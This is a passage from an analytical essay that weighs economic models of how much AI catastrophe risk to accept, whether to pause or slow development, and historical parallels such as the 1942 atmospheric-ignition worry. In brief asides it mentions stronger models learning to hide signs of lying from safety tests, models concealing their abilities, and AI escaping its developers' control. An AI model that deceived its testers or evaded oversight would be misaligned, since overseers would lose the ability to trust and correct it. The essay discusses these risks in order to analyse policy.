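Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and would raise the acceptable risk far more than any amount of money would. Extra money adds less and less to someone's life, but in this model the 150th year can be as good as the 50th, apart from a discount for being further away. People can also trade a lower chance of dying from disease directly against a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe, because both are risks of death.

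In Jones's model, someone who expects a 10% risk of catastrophe and whose utility function has a curvature of 2 should refuse an AI that only makes people rich but accept one that also halves the death rate. Jones assumes that halving rather than deriving it from evidence about medicine. He also compares adopting AI at a given risk with never adopting it, and acknowledges that waiting until the risk is lower may be better than either.

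### Paying for a lower risk

Society could also build AI and spend heavily on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4% of its output to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person.

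Jones then assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years, that money could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, he finds that the country should spend 15.8% of its output each year. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. He also runs 10 million simulations with a range of assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of output and is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It is zero in a third of them, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

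These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost each American more than $130,000. In his model, it would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. This mismatch seems to arise because the March 2025 draft uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year to calculate the cost to people. With the full cost included, even the first dollar of spending would not pay for itself under his main assumptions.

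A simpler argument supports spending much more on safety. At Jones's value of life, reducing the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $1,000 to each American, or roughly $340 billion altogether. A safety programme that achieved this for $50 billion would be well worth the money. Whether such a programme exists depends on how much the research reduces the risk, which Jones has to assume.

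Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They imagine AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and eventually takes over the important decisions. If its aims match human interests, the economy might grow as fast as computing power, which they put at 20–30% a year. If they don't, people may die out, either at once or some time later. A planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, and might prefer not to build such AI unless the risk could be cut to zero.

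Growiec and Prettner say that only unbounded utility overturns this result, because it allows wealth to outweigh any loss. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety. But Jones's table shows that longer lives can justify a large risk even with bounded utility. A planner who expects AI to cure ageing could therefore reach a very different conclusion from one who expects it mainly to increase output.

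### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the most extreme version of the argument from longer lives. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Using years of life instead of utility, the break-even formula gives 1 − 40/1,400, so building superintelligence would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

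The 97% limit depends on people valuing distant years as much as near ones. If they care 3% less about each successive year, the limit falls to about 44%. Bostrom also tries a utility function in which extra years lose value, but only very mildly. Under that function, without discounting, someone would accept a 40% chance of dying immediately to double the years they had left. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a 50% chance on those terms, and it is doubtful that many would accept 40% either.

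Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk and that each year of safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but roughly 2% of people would die during that year and lose their chance of a very long life.

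This calculation exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which leaves them 40 years to live on average. But by his own count 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population in a year. At a death rate of 0.8%, the best wait starting from a 20% risk is about eleven years rather than eight months. Eight months is far too short, though eleven years is somewhat too long because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

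Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study, much as Amodei thinks researchers can learn more from today's models than they could from those of 2023. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly afterwards. If the system exists today and has a 20% risk of catastrophe, the best pause is about 16 months, which would bring the risk down to roughly 10%. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." It works only if developers can stop once they have the system.

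Earlier medical progress could also weaken the case for speed. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then be less harmful to them than waiting ten years at today's death rates. Amodei's hope that AI will cure most major diseases within a decade is therefore a reason for speed only if the cures require the most dangerous systems. If a narrower system can find them, people can gain many of the extra years of life without the added risk.

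The Swedish mathematician Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's analysis. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom measures mainly how long and how well people live, when people also care about other things, including what happens after they die. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. The 1% is his guess, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because someone who wants her grandchildren to outlive her loses more in an extinction than her own remaining years.

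Bostrom argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want haste for their grandparents'. That seems reasonable for people who already exist, but it leaves out any wish for humanity to continue. One defence in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treats the paper's view as one caucus in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories share the decision.

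Häggström also objects that Bostrom can disown the conclusion by saying he only worked out what one ethical view implies. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom says at the start that other important factors matter, and later that his results alone do not imply any policy. Still, people can easily repeat a figure like 97% without its caveats. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026), under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

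### Counting future generations

By contrast, Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed, by his own summary, that very long delays in technology can in theory be best for everyone who might ever live, if they reduce existential risk. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years. Delaying its best period by a century loses one ten-millionth of it, while a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction loses a hundredth, which is 100,000 times as much. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years.

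Waiting is still risky if something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, weighs the risk from AI against these other dangers. It finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity.

Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. If launching AI today carries a 20% risk and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the risk is just under 1%. With Bostrom's death rate for people alive today, the same starting point gave a wait of eight months. If safety work cuts the risk by only 2% a year, humanity should accept a risk of about 5%, because the other dangers add up while research slowly reduces the risk from AI.

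The same post warns that selfish people who value their own survival have reason to accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. For example, a 70-year-old who runs an AI company might save her life by launching early, but a failure would mostly harm future generations.

Counting future people can favour either caution or risk-taking in these models. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a curvature of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a curvature of 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91% in both cases. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and he counts all the additional good lives. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

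These figures strongly support building AI eventually, but only weakly support building it soon. If people can build it later at lower risk, nearly all future generations will get the longer lives anyway. Only those who die during the delay miss out, and over a billion years they are a tiny fraction of everyone who could live.

Someone can care about future people as much as present ones and still reject the longtermist case against acceleration. Delay helps future generations only if it lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. If it only postpones the same risk, they gain nothing, and people alive today keep dying in the meantime. Delay could also increase the risk by giving the lead to less careful developers, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that faster growth might shorten a dangerous period. Someone who thinks these long-run effects are too uncertain to favour either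 side can reasonably decide based on the benefits to people alive now.

This is a good objection to delay in general, but a weaker one to a delay with a specific purpose. Most effects of a decision made this year will fade or become untraceable, but extinction is permanent. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If we count only people alive today, the work would save about 8 million lives on average. About 62 million people die each year, and an earlier launch might have saved many of them. If we count everyone who could live in the next billion years, the year of work is clearly worth it. The two sides could therefore agree on the facts but disagree about the delay because they count different people.

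Another argument for acceleration is that AI systems that replaced humanity could have good lives. Häggström mentions "successionists" who would favour such a replacement. Anyone who agrees should consider human extinction less bad and accept a higher risk of it. But the AIs would have to be conscious and live well, which nobody can currently establish, and the people they replaced would still have died.

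### What the models cannot supply

These models can show that a 10% risk of catastrophe would be too high for one set of gains and acceptable for another, but none of them can be used to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. That probability has to be supplied as an input. Jones calls his annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and surveys of AI researchers record only opinions.

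People also can't estimate the probability of catastrophe separately from the gains. Jones points out that the AI that could raise living standards most is probably also the most dangerous. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing should therefore not use a low risk estimate from someone who expects it to be an ordinary office tool.

Most of the calculations also treat catastrophe as death, with a utility of zero, but some outcomes could be worse than death. In the single bet with a tenfold gain and a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk was 13%. If failure meant lives as bad as today's are good, with a utility of −6, the acceptable risk would fall to 7%. Permanent control by a cruel government or a hostile AI might be that bad, and longer lives would make it worse.

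Small modelling choices and mistakes can change the answer too. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model so that a pause could make AI safer. In August 2025 he reported that the code behind his results on pausing had an error that sometimes made it miss the best choice. With the error fixed, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

How long to wait depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, so even a reliable estimate of today's risk would not settle the question. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this. In its main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If developers first put all their computing power into safety research and then resume development, the chance falls to 8%, even when the research is only about as productive as the plan requires. But the 75% figure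 and the usual productivity of safety research come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. If safety research is much less productive than the group judges, developers could spend the whole extra year on it and still face a risk far above the limit.

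## Does faster development raise or lower the total risk?

Developing technology faster can raise the total risk, as driving faster does in thick fog, or lower it, as driving faster does under shellfire. Jones and Bostrom mainly asked how large a risk people should accept. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, asked how the speed of development changes the risk itself.

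### State risk and transition risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes *state risk*, which people run for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, from *transition risk*, which comes from each new step. Two countries with nuclear missiles aimed at each other run a state risk every year until the standoff ends. A laboratory that creates a new virus runs a transition risk, and so does a company that switches on an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict.

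Imagine that humanity needs fifty years of development to reach a point where the danger ends, and that each year carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 9.5% (1 − 0.998^50). If people finish the same development in 25 years, the total depends on what the extra speed does to the yearly risk:

| Effect of doubling the speed | Yearly risk | Total over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk stays the same | 0.2% | 4.9% |
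| Yearly risk doubles | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| Yearly risk quadruples | 0.8% | 18.2% |

A pure state risk is the same each year however fast technology develops, so halving the development time roughly halves the total risk. Transition risk depends on the steps people take, and developing twice as fast means taking the same number of steps in half the time. If each step is as dangerous as before, the total doesn't change. Speed raises the total only when it makes the steps more dangerous, for instance because researchers have no time to learn from one experiment before they start the next.

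More generally, if the yearly risk is proportional to the speed raised to the power ζ, the total risk is roughly proportional to the speed raised to the power ζ − 1. The table uses 0, 1 and 2 for ζ. Nobody has measured ζ for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that ζ is implicitly 1 in Jones's models, so in those models people can reduce the total risk by stopping early but not by slowing down.

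Stopping development altogether is the safest choice if all the risk is transition risk, but the most dangerous if it is all state risk. A world with a constant 0.2% yearly risk would have an 86% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again.

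### Why a richer society might be safer

Hurrying through a dangerous period helps only if a safer one follows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect a safer period. Environmental economists have suggested that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to pay for clean air, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. Existential risk might follow a similar curve.

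In their model, technology sets the most that people could consume, A. A planner lets them consume a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous techniques. The yearly risk is then

risk = constant × A^α × x^β

Better technology raises the risk, but a planner can lower it by giving up consumption for safety. While people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal to them and the future they could lose is worth less, so the planner gives up nothing and the risk rises. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and the future matters more, until the planner starts to give some consumption up.

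How fast the risk then falls depends on the curvature of utility, which also determined how much risk people should accept in Jones's models. Under the best policy, the gain from consuming 1% more equals the harm from the extra risk, and that harm is proportional to the yearly risk multiplied by the value of the future. With a curvature of 2, doubling consumption halves the gain from another 1%. Because utility has a ceiling, the value of the future eventually stops rising, and each doubling of consumption must then halve the yearly risk too. As consumption keeps growing, the yearly risk shrinks fast enough that its total over all future time is finite, so humanity has some chance of never destroying itself.

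With logarithmic utility, each 1% increase in consumption adds the same amount of utility, so the value of the future rises only at a steady rate. The yearly risk then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and the total risk grows without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Survival in the model therefore requires a utility function with curvature above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that support a curvature in that range.

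In an illustration of the model with a curvature of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a yearly risk of about 0.1% today, the risk peaks around the middle of this century at a little under 0.2%. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of danger.

That is a small gain for such a large leap. In the long run, the yearly risk in this example falls by only 0.4% a year, so halving it takes about 170 years. The planner also sacrifices nothing for safety until about 2049. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this is unappealing and say that a small change to the formula would remove it. Even with that change, wealth that builds up over a century offers little protection from a technology that might become dangerous within five years.

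The model also assumes that if people held their consumption steady and spent everything else on protection, the risk would fall as technology improved (β is greater than α). If the risk rose despite this spending, only an endless fall in consumption could save them, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

The planner is probably the least realistic part of the model. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an earlier version, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that they will fear it however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner note that a failure to coordinate could stop a society from spending what it should on safety. They also limit the result to economies that people still control. If AI already made the important decisions, people's greater willingness to pay for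 safety would not help them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also requires protection to speed up along with everything else, and they give an example in which it doesn't. Safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, cutting the yearly risk in proportion to 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology advances. Humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving if technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, but catastrophe is certain if it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, because the total risk is then infinite. AI may be closer to this example than to the main model, since laws and treaties take years to negotiate even if AI development speeds up.

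Policy could, however, make transition risk less sensitive to speed. Once the planner has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk in the model as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ is the curvature. With β and γ both at 2, the threshold is 3, so going faster would be safer even if doubling the speed quadrupled the yearly risk (ζ = 2) before the planner responded. This result depends on the planner tightening safety immediately and on one precaution covering many experiments. Testing wastewater for new viruses fits the second condition because it protects against every laboratory, but safety equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the model overstates this advantage.

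In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner. They do not conclude that governments should leave technology alone, and they say the model gives no support to Andreessen's objections to heavy AI regulation. In a revised version of the paper (2025), they argue that some positive rate of growth usually minimises the risk, and that this rate may easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between wealth and safety, so even on this view technology can develop too fast.

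### Is the danger temporary?

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit thought humanity was passing through an unusually dangerous period that would end if people survived it. Writers on existential risk call this period the *time of perils*.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will end, and has shown that the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on whether it does. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, forever. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five, a worthwhile gain but far less than the billions of years longtermists hope to protect. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, humanity would need an average yearly risk of about 0.00007%, roughly 1,400 times lower than the 0.1% in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. Anyone who believes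 that the risk is high now and that the future is vast must also believe that the risk will fall enormously and stay low.

Thorstad complains that most people who believe this have given little argument for it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree. He also criticised an early version of their model, in which the risk grew with consumption, because the dangers that worry people most come from new technology rather than from consuming more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their later version, which ties the risk to technology, answers his criticism.

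It answers that criticism, but it shows only that sensible people could make the danger temporary, not that anyone is doing so. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that standard economic models predict a shift from growth to safety as societies get richer, and that the data seem to fit. For existential risk, the shift has been small so far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or about 0.0001% of its output. They think this greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work on smaller disasters that also helps with large ones.

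If Thorstad is right and the danger never ends, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed of development, though speed could still affect when. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a civilisation might last much longer by staying at a fairly safe level of technology than by hurrying to a permanently dangerous one. The case for speeding up is therefore strongest for people who are optimistic about the long run.

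### Learning before committing

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model knows how dangerous each technology is, but real governments have to find out. The best speed of development depends on how they can learn this.

If a technology has a 90% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 10% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, adopting it now produces an average net loss of 10 units (90 − 100). Suppose that waiting a year would reveal which kind it is, but would lose 5 units of benefit. Waiting would then produce an average gain of 85.5 units (0.9 × 95), because people would drop the technology if they learned it was harmful. But if only using the technology can reveal the danger, people face the same bad bet a year later. A small trial could solve this problem if small-scale use can do only small-scale harm, which is usually true of a medicine but not of a virus that could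 spread from one laboratory.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about a new technology's dangers as time passes. The technology raises productivity in many industries but might turn out to be harmful, and some industries could not easily give it up after adopting it. In their model, the best policy is to adopt it gradually at first, then faster if no bad news arrives. If the possible damage grows with productivity, a more powerful technology can call for slower adoption, because there is more to lose by committing early.

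Joshua Gans (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming instead that regulators learn about harms from watching people use AI in the real world. This generally favours faster adoption, because problems appear sooner and regulators can respond. The case is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they find a problem. This reasoning fits a chatbot that gives bad tax advice better than an AI that might escape its developers' control.

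Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. The firm learns both by scaling up and by waiting, but it can never scale the technology back down. It tends to go too far because it suffers less of the harm than society does or captures more than its share of the gains. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't.

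Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The limit caps how far the firm may have scaled the technology by each date, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and leaves the firm free below it. If the firm stops short of the cap, it may have learned something worrying. Because the firm is more eager to expand than society is, news bad enough to hold the firm back should worry society too, so the regulator has no reason to push the firm to expand further. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies offering this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would not want to replace later.

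The result depends largely on irreversibility. If the firm could undo everything after bad news, going ahead would harm society much less. The model has one firm and a regulator that can enforce its cap, so it doesn't cover rival companies or countries. It supports having a speed limit but doesn't specify what the limit should be. To set one, the regulator still has to judge how likely the technology is to be harmful.

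Gan treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. A laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable models and safety research. Running a model creates a state risk, because the model has more chances to do harm each month, and training a stronger one creates a transition risk. Safety research reduces both risks for the current model and every later one. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling and, because a rival might catch up, that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late.

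Without safety research, the final model in Gan's main scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the laboratory has to halve the danger almost six times. If it puts all its computing power into safety, and the research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take about 17. The laboratory has 30 months, which is the 18 that development would take at full speed plus the permitted year of delay. If safety research is only a little over half as productive as assumed, it takes the full 30 months and leaves no time for development. If it is less productive than that, no rule can keep the danger under the ceiling and the delay within a year.

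Gan's plan to do safety research first and then resume development works if the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The plan is feasible because computing power grows quickly. After a year's wait, the laboratory can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves the rest for more safety research. In the most cautious version, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

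The plan depends heavily on early safety research still working on much stronger models. A technique that catches today's models lying, for example, may fail on a stronger model that has learned to hide the signs. If half of the knowledge from early research becomes useless as models improve, the research has to be more productive than the AI Futures Project's judgments imply.

### What would people do with extra time?

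Slowing down can raise the risk if nobody learns anything from the extra time. In Gan's scenario, rules that reserve most of a laboratory's computing power for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if the safety research achieved nothing. The laboratory would still train the same dangerous models, but it would run each one for longer. A rule requiring the laboratory to use older models for its research would raise the chance by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come late, when the models are most dangerous.

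Amodei argued that the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to teach researchers much. He would use an extra year or two now for alignment research and public debate about how society should use AI.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to speed up work on regulators, auditing and legal liability. None of this required a model capable of deceiving anyone, so Amodei's objection is much stronger against a 2023 pause for technical research than against one for building institutions, though six months would have been a short time to build them.

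Delaying development in 2023 would have given people more time before today's models arrived, but no extra time to work with them. An early delay can still help courts, treaties and security measures, which mostly need time rather than access to the models. Research on how capable models deceive people requires those models, so a delay helps it more once they exist.

Few supporters of the earlier pause seem to have answered Amodei directly. Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter and now runs a competing AI company, responded that "Dario is right", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. He was endorsing the new proposal, and it is unclear whether he also agrees that the earlier pause made little sense.

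Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei is asking for too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping with the safety research. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

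Different assumptions about how productive safety research is could explain much of why some people would wait a year or two and others many years. At the rate in Gan's scenario, about 15 months of full-time safety research would halve the danger of later models five times, making them about thirty times less dangerous. If the research were a quarter as productive, the same reduction would take almost five years. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is today and still disagree about how long to wait.

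The timing of a slowdown also affects the total risk. In Gan's 18-month full-speed scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in roughly the last three months, when AI is improving fastest. Pausing at the beginning and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, but half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful, the best time to start the pause moves to the ninth month. Waiting until then lowers the risk by only about three percentage points more than pausing immediately. In the main scenario, the same kind of pause raises the risk if it starts after month 16.7, because the existing model is already so dangerous to run.

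Even if Amodei is right that better models make better research subjects, a developer that kept waiting for them could easily wait too long. But the scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering, so it doesn't show that a pause in 2023 would have been right.

Computing power that accumulates during a pause can also raise the risk afterwards, when laboratories use it to catch up. In Gan's scenario, however, an early year-long pause lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the laboratory then passes through the most dangerous stages more quickly. That result assumes that transition risk is proportional to speed, as in the middle row of the table above. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, a pause followed by rapid catch-up could be worse than steady progress.

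In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for technical and governance tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI development. The letter, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not say that anyone should slow down yet. The signatories would use any time gained to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The tools for slowing development also take time to build, so a government that waited for clear evidence of danger before starting on them would probably have them too late.

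### Changing the mix instead of the speed

People can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the speed of all research. Bostrom proposed this idea, called differential technology development, in 2002.

Suppose a new way of engineering viruses creates a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe until a new kind of vaccine ends the danger ten years later. The total risk is 4.9%. Doubling the speed of all research shortens the gap to five years and lowers the total risk to 2.5%, while halving the speed raises it to 9.5%. But if only the vaccine comes ten years earlier, or only the engineering technique comes ten years later, there is no dangerous period.

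Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a broader programme on this idea in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), partly in response to Andreessen. He calls it *d/acc*, short for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants people to favour inventions that make defence easier than attack, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He prefers defences that people can use without trusting a central authority, because an authority strong enough to protect everyone could also oppress them.

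This answers one of the main objections to slowing AI down, that someone would need the power to enforce it. But clean air and secure software would do little against an AI that could outthink the people defending themselves, and Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" might have no defence. Buterin seems to recognise these limits. In 2025 he suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, which would require a good deal of central authority.

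In his case for coceleration, Nielsen puts more weight on who pays for safety. He argues that markets supply too little of it when the harm is slow, hard to notice or borne by other people. An AI company will pay to stop its model from insulting customers, but it has much less reason to pay for wastewater testing that would catch an engineered virus, since everyone would benefit, not just its customers. Governments and charities therefore have to fund much of this work, and they could do so without slowing development.

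It is often hard to know in advance which research is protective. The scientists who accidentally made mousepox more lethal were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. Von Neumann expected dangerous and useful techniques to be closely connected, and AI safety is an example. Safety researchers helped develop a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This made models better behaved, but it also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to become a huge commercial success. Nielsen has argued that practical alignment work tends to speed up AI development because customers and investors want systems that follow instructions.

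Safety research that also speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI can still be worthwhile. Suppose ordinary safety work reduces the danger by 10% a year, and a new technique would reduce it by another 5% but bring dangerous AI closer. The technique is worth having if it brings that AI forward by less than about six months, since six months of ordinary work would have achieved the same reduction. Testing whether a model is hiding its abilities probably meets this standard easily, because it adds little to what the model can do, but a method for making AI agents more reliable over long tasks may well not.

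Safety research can also make AI models more capable, a side effect that Gan leaves out of his model. A laboratory that devoted a whole year to safety might find that its models had become more capable anyway. This side effect would also make it hard to enforce rules about how companies divide their work between safety and capability. A regulator that required companies to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety would have to decide which projects counted, and every company would want to include the ones that improved its products.

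## What did earlier scientists do when their work might cause a catastrophe?

Long before AI, physicists and biologists had to decide whether to go ahead with work that some of them feared could kill vast numbers of people. In each case, it helps to ask who warned of the danger, who assessed it, what limit they set, who could have stopped the work, and what happened.

### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

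In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If it made the air hot enough, pairs of nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat more air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned.

Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the danger seriously enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the two men discussed it at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that they needed more experiments. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did some calculations and found that ignition was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview printed in full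 in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He thought he had convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer soon after. At Los Alamos, Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem more thoroughly.

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which pass through the surrounding air and carry the energy away. The physicists compared the two rates at different temperatures and found that the losses were always larger. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe explained that stars, unlike air, can keep burning because radiation takes so long to escape from their centers that they stay hot.

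Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that fusion was about as likely as the size of the nuclei allowed, and that every reaction released as much energy as it could. Under these assumptions, the margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose.

The first test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote their best-known account of the calculations, a secret report for the Los Alamos National Laboratory, in 1946. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, mistakenly describes this report as if it came before the test, and complains that the test went ahead even though the report's last sentence called further work on the subject "highly desirable". But his broader point still holds, because the physicists had no measurements of nitrogen fusion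 in 1945 either.

It is unclear whether anyone set a limit on the acceptable risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article based on an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she reported that he would let the project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, nine times lower. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance of destroying the world. A limit of three in a million would have allowed for about 7,000 deaths on average, since roughly 2.3 billion people were alive at the time.

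Compton and Oppenheimer could press for a halt, but the public could not object because the project was secret. Bethe believed that Compton never saw the calculations. If he was right, and Buck's story is also true, Compton set the limit but had not read the evidence that the bomb met it. Teller recalled for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the physicists a separate place to work, so the fear of a catastrophe became a reason to organise the bomb project better.

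Before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain it would not, and had worried only that a component he had helped design would fail. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, using an accelerator built for the purpose. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the data. They found that fusion was even less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

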